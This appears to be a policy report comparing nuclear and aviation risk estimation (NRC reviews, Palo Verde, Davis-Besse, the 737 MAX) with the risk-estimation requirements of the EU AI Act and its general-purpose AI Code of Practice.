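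The NRC also has its own Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models of American reactors, which its analysts use to grade inspection findings. Staff can also use them to check whether a licensee's estimate is plausible. Suppose a licensee calculates that a change would add 3 × 10⁻⁶ to its CDF, and the SPAR model gives 2 × 10⁻⁵. Either figure could be wrong, but staff would have good reason to find out which assumptions explain the difference.

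Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because NRC analysts need the licensee's drawings and procedures to model its plant and often use the same kinds of data and methods. If the licensee's PRA, like the NRC's models, leaves out causes that disable different systems at once, the two estimates could match and both be too low.

Building models also gives NRC staff experience they would not gain from reviewing other people's. The agency carried out its own Level 3 PRA of a site with two reactors (NRC, 2022).

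### A generator failure at Palo Verde

A dispute over the Palo Verde plant in Arizona shows that NRC staff do not always use these checks. According to the NRC's *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (2017), one of Unit 3's emergency diesel generators failed catastrophically during a routine test on 15 December 2016. The unit had only one other, and its licence allowed it to run with one generator for up to ten days. The repair would take much longer, so the owner asked the NRC to extend the limit to 21 days and then to 62.

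The NRC approved the longer extension on 4 January 2017, 20 days after the failure. Troy Pruett, a senior NRC manager whose division oversaw inspectors at the plant, filed a formal dissent against both approvals. The agency set up a panel to examine his objections, and it reported in June. Lochbaum (2017), a long-standing critic of the NRC who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), summarised the panel's 18 observations in *NRC's Decision Making*, but many of them were critical even in the panel's own wording.

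The panel confirmed that the NRC's safety evaluation for the first approval did not include an independent check of the owner's risk estimate, which the panel thought deserved closer scrutiny. It found no guidance on when staff should use SPAR models, so the choice appeared to be up to each reviewer. It also found no established guidance on how staff should judge whether an owner's risk evaluation was adequate.

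The owner's PRA made the particularly questionable assumption that no other safety equipment would be out of service for testing or maintenance while the generator was broken. The panel found this inconsistent with NRC guidance and with the owner's commitment on routine maintenance and testing during the second extension. Lochbaum described the assumption as meaning that all the other emergency equipment would work perfectly, but in PRA "out of service for testing or maintenance" normally covers only planned outages, and the equipment can still break down.

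Leaving maintenance out of a risk model can greatly change its results. Suppose a backup pump fails 1 time in 100 when needed and is out for maintenance another 1 per cent of the time. The chance that it is unavailable is then about 2 per cent. A model that ignores maintenance halves that figure and the estimated frequency of any accident that depends on the pump being unavailable.

The panel also had concerns about common-cause failure. In the first approval, staff did not adequately document how they had considered whether the same fault could disable the surviving generator. The second approval, unlike the first, formally committed the owner to shutting down the reactor if workers found that it could. Staff could not give the panel a sufficient reason for the difference.

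The NRC had refused a similar request in 2015, when the owner of the Cook plant in Michigan asked to run a reactor for up to 65 days with one generator unavailable. The panel could find no difference between the two requests. According to UCS's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the approval for Palo Verde contradicted four other NRC decisions on nearly the same issue.

The panel was divided over whether the NRC should have approved the extensions, and Lochbaum reported that a majority sided with NRC management. The panel's criticisms do not prove that running the reactor was unsafe, and staff have less time to review emergency requests than ordinary ones. But the panel examined the estimate only after the NRC had relied on it. The agency had a way to produce its own estimate but no rule for when staff should use it.

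### Reactors with little operating experience

Checking a PRA is harder when the reactor has not been built yet. In 2016 the NRC listed the difficulties for new designs of conventional water-cooled reactors. The plant has no operating history or finished procedures, there are no experienced operators to interview, and reviewers cannot walk through it. The company may not know where all the cables will run. The NRC therefore generally accepts Category I for these PRAs when a company applies for design approval or a combined licence, and asks the company to document the extra uncertainty.

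Some parts of the standard can also give misleading results for safer designs. To save work, analysts screen out hazards that contribute little to the risk at existing plants. Suppose they may ignore any hazard that would damage the core less than once in a million years. At a plant with a CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵, such a hazard would add at most 2.5 per cent. If a new design has a CDF of 10⁻⁸ from everything else, a hazard just below the cut-off would add almost 100 times that, and the PRA would leave it out.

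The NRC did not require a peer review when a company applied for certification of a new design. It also recognised that an outside team would probably not know every aspect of the design in detail. The people who know a design best usually work for the company that created it.

Reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt are even less familiar, and are the closest nuclear parallel to a new technology such as frontier AI. In March 2022 the NRC published *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities*, its trial guide for their PRAs, which it numbers Regulatory Guide 1.247. Staff modelled it on Regulatory Guide 1.200. It endorses, with exceptions, a 2021 ASME/ANS standard for these reactors, along with the Nuclear Energy Institute's peer review procedure.

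The trial guide calls for a wider PRA than the guide for conventional reactors does. Applicants have to consider every source of radioactive material at the plant and every operating state, and follow each accident from the initiating event to its radiological consequences. They therefore have to model more of each accident than the owner of a conventional plant normally does, and they have far fewer records to draw on.

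The NRC also expects less from the checking process for newer reactors. It says that following Regulatory Guide 1.200 will "obviate" the need for an in-depth staff review of a conventional plant's PRA, but says only that the trial guide for newer reactors will help reduce that need. This caution is justified, because standards and peer reviews are most useful when the people who write and apply them already know how similar machines fail.

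Peer reviewers also depend more on the developer. The Nuclear Energy Institute has the company tell them how its approach to safety differs from that of reactors they may know, and how this affects the PRA. The reviewers need this explanation, but it means they learn about the design partly from the company whose model they are judging. If the company has overlooked a way for the reactor to fail, the explanation will probably omit it too.

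The NRC's positions in a trial guide are not final. The original trial ended in May 2024, and in August 2026 the NRC reissued the guide with minimal changes. The agency explained in its notice, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), that testing the guide on actual applications was the best way to resolve the remaining technical issues. The new trial lasts three years after the comment period ends in October 2026, and the NRC may extend it.

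The guide for conventional reactors also began as a trial version, the NRC's *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2004), which staff revised in 2007, 2009 and 2020. But by 2004, American companies had been running conventional reactors for decades. With the newer types, the NRC may have to decide on the first licences while it is still working out how to judge the PRAs that support them.

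Operating experience will eventually help. A company with a combined licence has to upgrade its PRA at least every four years, and can replace borrowed failure rates with rates from its own records as they accumulate. Those records will be much more informative about common faults, such as pumps that do not start, than about rare combinations of failures. The NRC will also have to approve the reactor before any of these records exist.

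## When have regulators relied on risk estimates that misled them?

At Palo Verde, the NRC relied on an owner's estimate that nobody at the agency had checked. In a more serious case fifteen years earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the agency's own staff produced the misleading estimate.

### The Davis-Besse decision

In the spring of 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack went far enough around, the pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle, and coolant would escape through the hole. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection meant shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled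 at the end of March 2002.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and that a FirstEnergy manager agreed Davis-Besse probably did too. The plant's licence prohibited such leakage. But NRC staff believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on that ground, and they could get that proof only if the plant shut down.

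The staff instead drafted an order on the grounds that conditions at the plant might be hazardous. They had no guidance for such an order, so they borrowed the five principles that the NRC applies to licence changes. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of them, and they later concluded that it probably failed the fifth. On 21 November they sent the draft order to the commissioners.

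At the end of the month FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February and, until then, to run the reactor slightly cooler and have a specific operator ready to start emergency cooling. Brian Sheron, the key decision-maker at the NRC, asked his staff whether they could accept the February date, and three of them objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to operate until then. Nobody did, and the NRC dropped the order. Saying yes to the second question was much harder than objecting to the date, because doubters would have had to assert a danger that only an inspection could confirm.

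On 7 March 2002, during the shutdown, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel lid. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was still holding the coolant in. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking.

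### The estimate and what it left out

The staff estimated that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of coolant with a frequency of 2 × 10⁻² per year. They took from FirstEnergy a probability of 2.7 × 10⁻³ that such an accident would damage the core. The increase in CDF was therefore:

(2 × 10⁻²) × (2.7 × 10⁻³) = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

The NRC staff's estimate was more than five times the largest increase that the agency would normally consider in a licence request. FirstEnergy's estimate was about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which was within that limit. The staff's figure was higher mainly because they did not count earlier inspections that might have caught the cracks.

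NRC officials later argued that the limit applies to a yearly average and that the extra operation lasted only seven weeks, or 0.13 of a year. That made the increase about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which they rounded to 5 × 10⁻⁶. Three nuclear engineering professors who reviewed the estimate for GAO called this interpretation "at best unusual". That seems too harsh, since licensees do average the risk of temporary outages over a year. But NRC guidance on relaxing a plant's operating limits also suggested a maximum increase of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the probability of core damage, a tenth of the officials' estimate. GAO also found no sign that anyone had made the averaging argument before February 2004.

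The larger problem was that the estimate covered only nozzles breaking off. It left out corrosion and lengthwise cracks, which seldom break a nozzle but do let coolant out. Staff knew coolant was leaking somewhere in the plant but assumed it would flash into steam and leave harmless dry crystals. The professors concluded that an analysis including corrosion would probably have shown an unacceptable risk and clearly supported a prompt shutdown.

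Nobody knows exactly how close the lining came to bursting. One calculation suggested that it could have held twice Davis-Besse's normal pressure of 2,185 pounds per square inch and lasted at least another year. In later tests on a spare vessel lid with a similar cavity, one sample burst at 2,700 and the other at 2,000, which is below the plant's normal pressure.

### The argument over blame

The NRC's Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The commissioners replied in the NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003) that four of his five findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". They accepted only part of the fifth, agreeing that staff should have documented the decision sooner and understood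 FirstEnergy's safety measures better. For example, the NRC learned after approving the delay that the operator assigned to emergency cooling would also have other jobs.

The commissioners' best argument was that the nozzle cracks fell within the range that staff had predicted. They added that nobody at the NRC knew about the corrosion, so criticising the decision because of it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". This is a fair defence of the crack analysis, but the staff had used that analysis to decide whether the whole reactor could keep running, and the NRC already had several clues to the corrosion. Rust particles and boric acid had repeatedly clogged filters at the plant, and a FirstEnergy engineer had shown an NRC inspector a photograph of rust streaks on the vessel lid.

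GAO found no records that could confirm or refute the claim about money. It found that the decision process lacked credibility, though it did not necessarily question the decision itself, given what the NRC knew. The NRC did not explain its reasoning to FirstEnergy for a year.

The agency then required more thorough inspections of vessel lids and trained its inspectors on boric acid. By March 2004 it had carried out 21 of the 51 recommendations from its own review. It rejected GAO's advice to write specific guidance on shutdowns, arguing that its existing guidance was sufficient. It also rejected GAO's advice to assess each company's safety culture, which it said was subjective and too close to managing the plant. It later took steps towards both recommendations, adopting an internal procedure for risk-informed decisions on urgent problems and, from 2006, considering safety culture in its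 plant oversight.

### The 737 MAX

Aviation regulators also depend on companies' judgements about risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects a manufacturer to classify each possible failure by its effects, and the class determines how rare the failure has to be.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Smaller safety margins or a much busier crew | 10⁻⁵ |
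| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

FAA guidance adds a deterministic requirement that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. If a manufacturer classifies a failure as less severe than it is, neither the stricter probability limit nor this requirement is applied to it.

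Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight control function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. Boeing classified the hazard of unintended activation in normal flight as major, and it let MCAS depend on one sensor at a time. According to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the movement. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator, but reproduced only the tail movement and not the sensor fault behind it. In the two fatal accidents, the false sensor reading also made the control column vibrate and caused conflicting speed and altitude displays, so the pilots had to diagnose several problems at once.

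The assumption about pilots mattered more than any component failure rate. Suppose a sensor fault triggers MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours. If every crew keeps control, the design meets the limit for a major failure. If one crew in 100 loses control, the same fault destroys an aircraft once every 10 million hours, a rate 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the largest tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the classification stayed the same. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to reflect the changes. The panel also found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted.

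Many of the people approving Boeing's work were Boeing employees acting for the FAA. The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016, and that key FAA engineers did not know about the larger tail movement. The House transportation committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic, and it found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

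The first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the correct procedure, and in December its analysts estimated that without a redesign the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. They had assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and in March 2019 a second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia. This time the estimate was high enough to cause alarm, but the FAA trusted the reminder to pilots to keep the aircraft safe until the redesign was ready.

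The FAA's acting head told Congress that his staff had spent 110,000 hours certifying the aircraft. Boeing pointed out that pilots already had a procedure for a tail that moved by itself. A crew had used it to save the Indonesian aircraft the day before the crash, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The procedure could work, but one rescue with an extra pilot is weak evidence that nearly every crew would manage it. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once per event. A December 2020 law also stops the FAA from delegating the approval of certain critical features until it has validated the assumptions about human behaviour.

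### The critics' case against plant risk studies

The Union of Concerned Scientists had already criticized some of the weaknesses at Davis-Besse. In its report *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Lochbaum (2000) argued that PRAs assumed that plants obeyed every rule, contained no design errors, did not age and had reactor vessels that could not fail. Yet owners had reported more than 1,000 violations a year, and the NRC had counted 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994. In 1999, the NRC's research director had told the commissioners that leaving out design errors was "a recognized weakness".

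Lochbaum also compared two plants built from the same blueprints, Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas. According to their owners' studies, a flood in the same electrical room was ten times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. The owner of Watts Bar in Tennessee first estimated one core damage accident in 3,030 years, then recalculated it as one in 12,500. The change brought the plant within the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000.

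The NRC's expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, rejected most of this in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*. It replied that the number of violations is a poor measure of danger, since only about 1 per cent of the design violations in 1998 had any safety significance. It added that plants of the same design often differ in equipment and procedures, but its example was a different pair of plants and did not explain the gap between Callaway and Wolf Creek. It agreed that PRAs needed quality standards, which engineering societies were already writing, and that the public needed better access to the studies. Without that access, outsiders could not tell whether the owner of Watts Bar had corrected a mistake or adjusted its model until it got an acceptable answer.

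The committee said that PRAs did include reactor vessel failure, but that its estimated contribution to risk was negligible, at well under five failures per million reactor-years. It was discussing vessels that become brittle under radiation, a process engineers understood and monitored. Acid was probably already corroding the reactor vessel lid at Davis-Besse when the committee wrote this.

In a follow-up, Lochbaum (2017) reported that the industry's risk estimates for ten serious inspection findings since 2000 averaged 12.7 per cent of the NRC's. This fits the worry that companies choose favourable assumptions, but the sample exaggerates the gap. It includes only cases the NRC had rated as serious, so it would leave out any in which the company's estimate was high and the NRC's was low.

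### Does PRA mostly serve to relax the rules?

Lochbaum also accused the NRC of using unreliable studies to cut tests and inspections. For instance, one plant in Iowa got permission to test certain valves every ten years instead of every two. He quoted NRC staff as admitting in 1998 that it might be very difficult to show that risk-informed changes would substantially improve safety.

The ACRS answered that this impression came from the order of events. PRA had first led to new requirements, including rules on plants that lose all AC power, and only later became mature enough for identifying requirements that did little good.

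The cost of PRA gives the critics some support. Kee and Johnson (2016), in *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications*, estimate that maintaining a PRA at a site with two reactors costs about $1 million a year. They argue that owners have little reason to spend more than the legal minimum unless savings offset the expense. So when PRA is voluntary, companies will tend to bring the NRC the analyses that save them money. But the savings can be small. Testing equipment less often saves such a site at most about $250,000 a year, and many owners who spent over $6 million on fire PRAs thought they had gained little. The NRC can also use PRA against a company, as it does when it grades inspection findings.

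### Defence in depth after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose owner had prepared for less than 6 metres. The water disabled emergency power for several reactors at once, so layers of protection that should have been independent failed together.

That July, an NRC task force reported that American plants could safely keep operating, but it called the agency's rules for rare, severe events a patchwork of requirements and voluntary industry programmes. Its first recommendation was a coherent framework that would balance defence in depth with risk estimates.

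In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to have portable pumps, generators and other means of keeping fuel cool after an extreme natural event, without first asking how likely such an event was. But in 2014 the commissioners turned down a staff proposal to set out what they expected of defence in depth, and in 2016 they decided to keep the existing framework, which they considered adequate.

In 2019 the commissioners made the equipment requirement permanent. They voted three to two to remove a provision that would have required all plants to protect the equipment against recalculated flood and earthquake hazards. The majority preferred to handle those hazards plant by plant.

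### Four ways a number can mislead

A missing scenario is the hardest fault to find, because nothing in the calculation points to it. The professors who advised GAO criticised the NRC for not analysing the uncertainty in its Davis-Besse estimate, but a wider uncertainty range for the risk of broken nozzles would still have left out corrosion. Several NRC staff told the professors that defence in depth covers unknown events. It often does, but at Davis-Besse the unknown event was corrosion that was destroying one of the layers of defence.

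Favourable assumptions are easier to catch if someone has written them down. FirstEnergy excluded the four nozzles at the centre of the lid from its calculation because an analysis had judged that they would not crack, but three of them had cracked all the way through. A reviewer could have put all four back into the calculation and seen how much the answer changed. Similarly, the FAA could have asked what would happen if pilots took ten seconds to react.

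Data become outdated when the machine changes, as MCAS did, or when new evidence appears. Published industry tests had shown by 1998 that boric acid corrodes hot steel quickly. An NRC official said staff had not considered the results because the research institute had never formally submitted them, and the institute noted that the NRC charges a fee for submissions. More sophisticated modelling would not have helped unless someone was responsible for looking for new evidence.

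Pressure to decide affects how people handle a number as well as what they do with it. Several NRC staff described pressure from industry, Congress and the commissioners to keep plants running. Their first estimate of how often a nozzle would fail was 3.4 × 10⁻² per year, which an analyst lowered to 2 × 10⁻² as a "best estimate". Without that change and the later rounding, the yearly average increase in CDF would have been:

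(3.4 × 10⁻²) × (2.7 × 10⁻³) × 0.13 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵

That is above the NRC's limit of 10⁻⁵, while the final figure of 5 × 10⁻⁶ is below it. There is no evidence that anyone adjusted the numbers to get under the limit. But by 2004 the staff could barely reconstruct why they had made the changes, and the people involved in the decision disagreed about where the estimate came from.

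## What risk estimates does EU law require from AI developers?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that train the most capable models to assess and reduce certain risks, but not to estimate them numerically. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice must also estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk, although they may do so in words. The NRC staff who assessed Davis-Besse could compare their estimate with an official limit, but the EU has set no such limit for AI.

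### The binding law

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. For models released before that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This is close to the engineering definition, but it does not specify whether a company should multiply the two, a practice Kaplan and Garrick considered misleading.

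"Systemic risk" is a narrower term that, according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, covers risks with a significant impact on the EU market, either because of their reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses and customers that rely on the model. The risk must also be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the risk from a scam e-mail would not count if a much weaker model could write an equally convincing one.

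The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Article 55 gives the companies that provide such models four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
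- to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty comes closest to requiring an estimate. Since the Act defines risk by probability and severity, a company can hardly assess a risk without forming a view on both. But Article 55 does not specify what form that view must take, and a company could argue that a reasoned description is enough.

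### What signing the code changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives companies a more detailed way to comply. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. Only one of its three chapters deals with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter with a statement by the experts in charge of it. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's training threshold within a few years.

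A company can comply with the Act without signing the code. According to the European Commission, a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets its obligations, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

According to the Commission, signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) both say that signing gives a presumption of conformity, which is a stronger legal benefit than the Commission describes.

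### From a scenario to an estimate

A signatory has to carry out a full risk assessment at least before it puts a model on the market. It starts by identifying the risks. Four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, negotiators disagreed over whether this list should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to risks such as violations of fundamental rights, which may already be affecting vulnerable people but would be harder for companies to quantify. The four compulsory risks barely cover fundamental rights, but signatories must still consider those rights when they look for further systemic risks.

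Under Measure 2.2, the company develops scenarios for each risk. Suppose a developer is worried that criminals could use its model to attack a power grid. In one scenario, a group uses the model to find an unknown flaw in the grid's control software, breaks in and causes a week-long blackout.

Measure 3.3 then requires risk modelling, which the code defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk could become real. The developer might break its scenario into steps. It expects 10 groups a year to try. It thinks that 1 in 5 will get past the model's safeguards, and that 1 in 100 of those will cause a blackout they could not have caused without the model:

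10 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.02 per year

That is a chance of about 2 per cent a year. If the developer estimates that between 5 and 20 groups will try, the range is 1 to 4 per cent. This is the same kind of calculation as in a reactor PRA, but the inputs are much less reliable, because the developer has to guess how many criminals will try, while nuclear analysts can look up how often pumps have failed.

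Signatories may use a different method, but the code requires their risk modelling to be "at least state-of-the-art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. As written, this is more demanding than American nuclear practice, since for most purposes the NRC accepts PRAs that only reach the state of practice. But nuclear reviewers can check a PRA against hundreds of pages of agreed technical requirements, while the code does not list which methods of modelling AI risk qualify.

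Measure 3.4 contains the central requirement: signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. The estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The code gives three examples of formats, which the developer could apply to the blackout as follows:

| Format | The developer's estimate |
|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "Moderate" |
| Qualitative matrix | Probability: unlikely. Impact: high |
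| Quantitative matrix | 1–4% a year × €1–5 billion of damage |

All three formats are acceptable, but some are more informative than others. A score of "moderate" combines probability and severity, so a reader cannot tell whether it means a small chance of severe harm or a large chance of minor harm. The qualitative matrix separates the two, but the code does not define "unlikely", so two developers could submit identical entries to the AI Office for probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

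Numerical estimates also let a developer combine risks. A signatory has to decide whether the overall systemic risk from its model is acceptable, as well as each individual risk. If four independent risks each have a 1 per cent chance of happening in a year, the chance that at least one happens is almost 4 per cent. A developer can't do the same calculation for four risks rated only as "unlikely".

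The requirement to use state-of-the-art estimation methods could eventually lead companies to estimate risk numerically. If quantitative estimates became normal at the research frontier, a signatory would find it harder to defend a one-word estimate, though it could still point out that the code expressly allows one.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

The company then compares the model with acceptance criteria, which the company writes itself. For the four compulsory risks, Measure 4.1 requires the company to define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For other systemic risks, the company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

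The developer in the blackout example might place its model in a middle tier if the model can find unknown flaws in grid software with an expert's help, and in the top tier if it can do so alone. These are capability thresholds. Under the code, the company may also add other measures to a tier, including risk estimates, but does not have to. For example, the top tier could require both the ability to find flaws alone and an estimated chance above 1 per cent a year of a blackout costing more than €1 billion, which would make it partly a risk threshold.

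This weakens the link between the estimate and the decision. A 2 per cent chance of a blackout cannot be compared directly with a tier that only describes the model's capabilities, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as comparing risk estimates with predefined criteria. The company must take its estimate into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the estimate does not have to determine the decision.

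In that respect the code resembles risk-informed regulation more than risk-based regulation. The important difference is that under the code each company decides how much risk is acceptable and then has to justify its criteria to the AI Office, whereas the NRC adopted safety goals itself, after arguing over them in public for years.

The company must also include a safety margin that allows for errors in its assessment, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose the top tier begins when the model solves 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. If the company's earlier tests underestimated its models by up to 10 percentage points, it could treat the tier as reached at 40 per cent. This margin would protect against errors as large as those it has already found, but it would not help if the tasks measured the wrong skill.

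Under Measure 4.2, a signatory will proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

Some companies' frameworks contain a "marginal-risk" clause, which may offer a way around this. The clause lets a company consider going ahead if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe system. At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

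The clauses have some logic, because if criminals can already use a rival's model to attack the grid, a second model with the same abilities may add little danger. But the rival could use the same argument for its next release. The NRC makes licensees track the cumulative effect of their small risk increases, but no single AI company can do that for the whole industry.

### What the AI Office receives

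The company explains its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires it to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company must also explain how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

As supporting material, Measure 7.3 requires the risk estimates, the results of the risk modelling, the main assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model, and all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test. The company must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

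If the developer's safeguards stopped nobody, all 10 groups would get through and the chance of a blackout would be about 10 per cent a year instead of 2. From these numbers, the AI Office could see that the claim of acceptable risk depends heavily on the safeguards stopping four groups out of five, and could ask for evidence that they do. It could question much less in a report that only called the risk "possible" without safeguards and "unlikely" with them.

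The Model Report is a notification, not an application for a licence. A signatory has to provide it by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the signatory supplies an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. A reactor owner that asks to change its licence has to wait for the NRC's approval, whereas a signatory can release its model on its own judgement, and the AI Office might not begin reading the justification until after the release.

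The company must update the report when something seriously undermines its justification, such as a serious incident or a near miss. For its most capable models, it must generally do so at least every six months. These updates could prevent out-of-date assessments like Boeing's for the 737 MAX, if the company recognises which changes matter.

### How the final text differs from the third draft

The drafters published their third draft in March 2025, four months before the final version. It set out general commitments, which separate documents filled in with detailed measures. Three of the commitments show how the approach changed:

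| Subject | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Analyse risks to understand their severity and probability | Estimate the probability and severity of harm |
| Decision | Use the comparison with the acceptance criteria to inform the decision | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Safeguards | Reduce risks to acceptable levels, and further as appropriate | Ensure that the risks are acceptable |

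The final wording on the decision is firmer, because a company that only promises to let a comparison "inform" its decision could still release a model that fails the company's own criteria. "Estimate" is also more concrete than "understand", although Measure 3.4 expressly allows estimates without numbers.

The final commitment requires less on safeguards than the draft did. The draft resembled the British duty to keep reducing nuclear risk even after meeting the official targets, while the final version is closer to the American nuclear safety goals. The difference matters more for AI than for reactors because AI companies choose their own targets.

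### Predicting when a model will become more dangerous

The code comes closest to requiring numbers in Measure 1.1. Each signatory must estimate, for every systemic risk for which it has defined tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The blackout developer might write that its models will reach the top tier between mid-2027 and the end of 2028. Or it might put the chance of reaching that tier at 20 per cent by June 2027, 50 per cent by the end of 2027 and 80 per cent by the end of 2028.

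These forecasts concern the model's abilities rather than the harm it might do, so they are not risk estimates in the Act's sense. However, they can be checked sooner than risk estimates. If a company repeatedly forecasts that a tier is two years away and reaches it in six months, the AI Office will know to distrust its next forecast. By contrast, an estimated 2 per cent yearly chance of a blackout could go unconfirmed for decades, as von Hippel's doubt about rare core melts suggests.

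Companies may also consider pooled forecasts and surveys that they produce with other developers. Pooling can reduce the effect of one company's unusual optimism or pessimism, and it draws on research that no outsider has seen. It is less useful if all the companies misjudge the same trend. An agreed industry forecast could make that error harder to spot because no company's figure would stand out. A consensus method has the same effect in nuclear PRA.

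In February 2026 the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, as a forum for companies that want to cooperate on applying the code consistently. The taskforce's fourth meeting, in July, dealt with marginal-risk clauses, copyright and ways of monitoring models after release. Monitoring could eventually improve risk estimates. For example, a developer that recorded how often users tried to attack power grids could replace part of its guess about the 10 groups with data.

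### Who has signed, and what they publish

The code had 29 signatories when the taskforce began, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Meta refused to sign in July 2025, as *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* notes, but it still has to comply with the Act.

Before the code, companies' published safety frameworks contained little that would count as a risk estimate. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* reports that companies often neglected risk modelling and typically just compared test results with capability thresholds. These comparisons estimated what the models could do, not the likelihood of harm. The article therefore considers the code's requirements on risk modelling and estimation a major advance.

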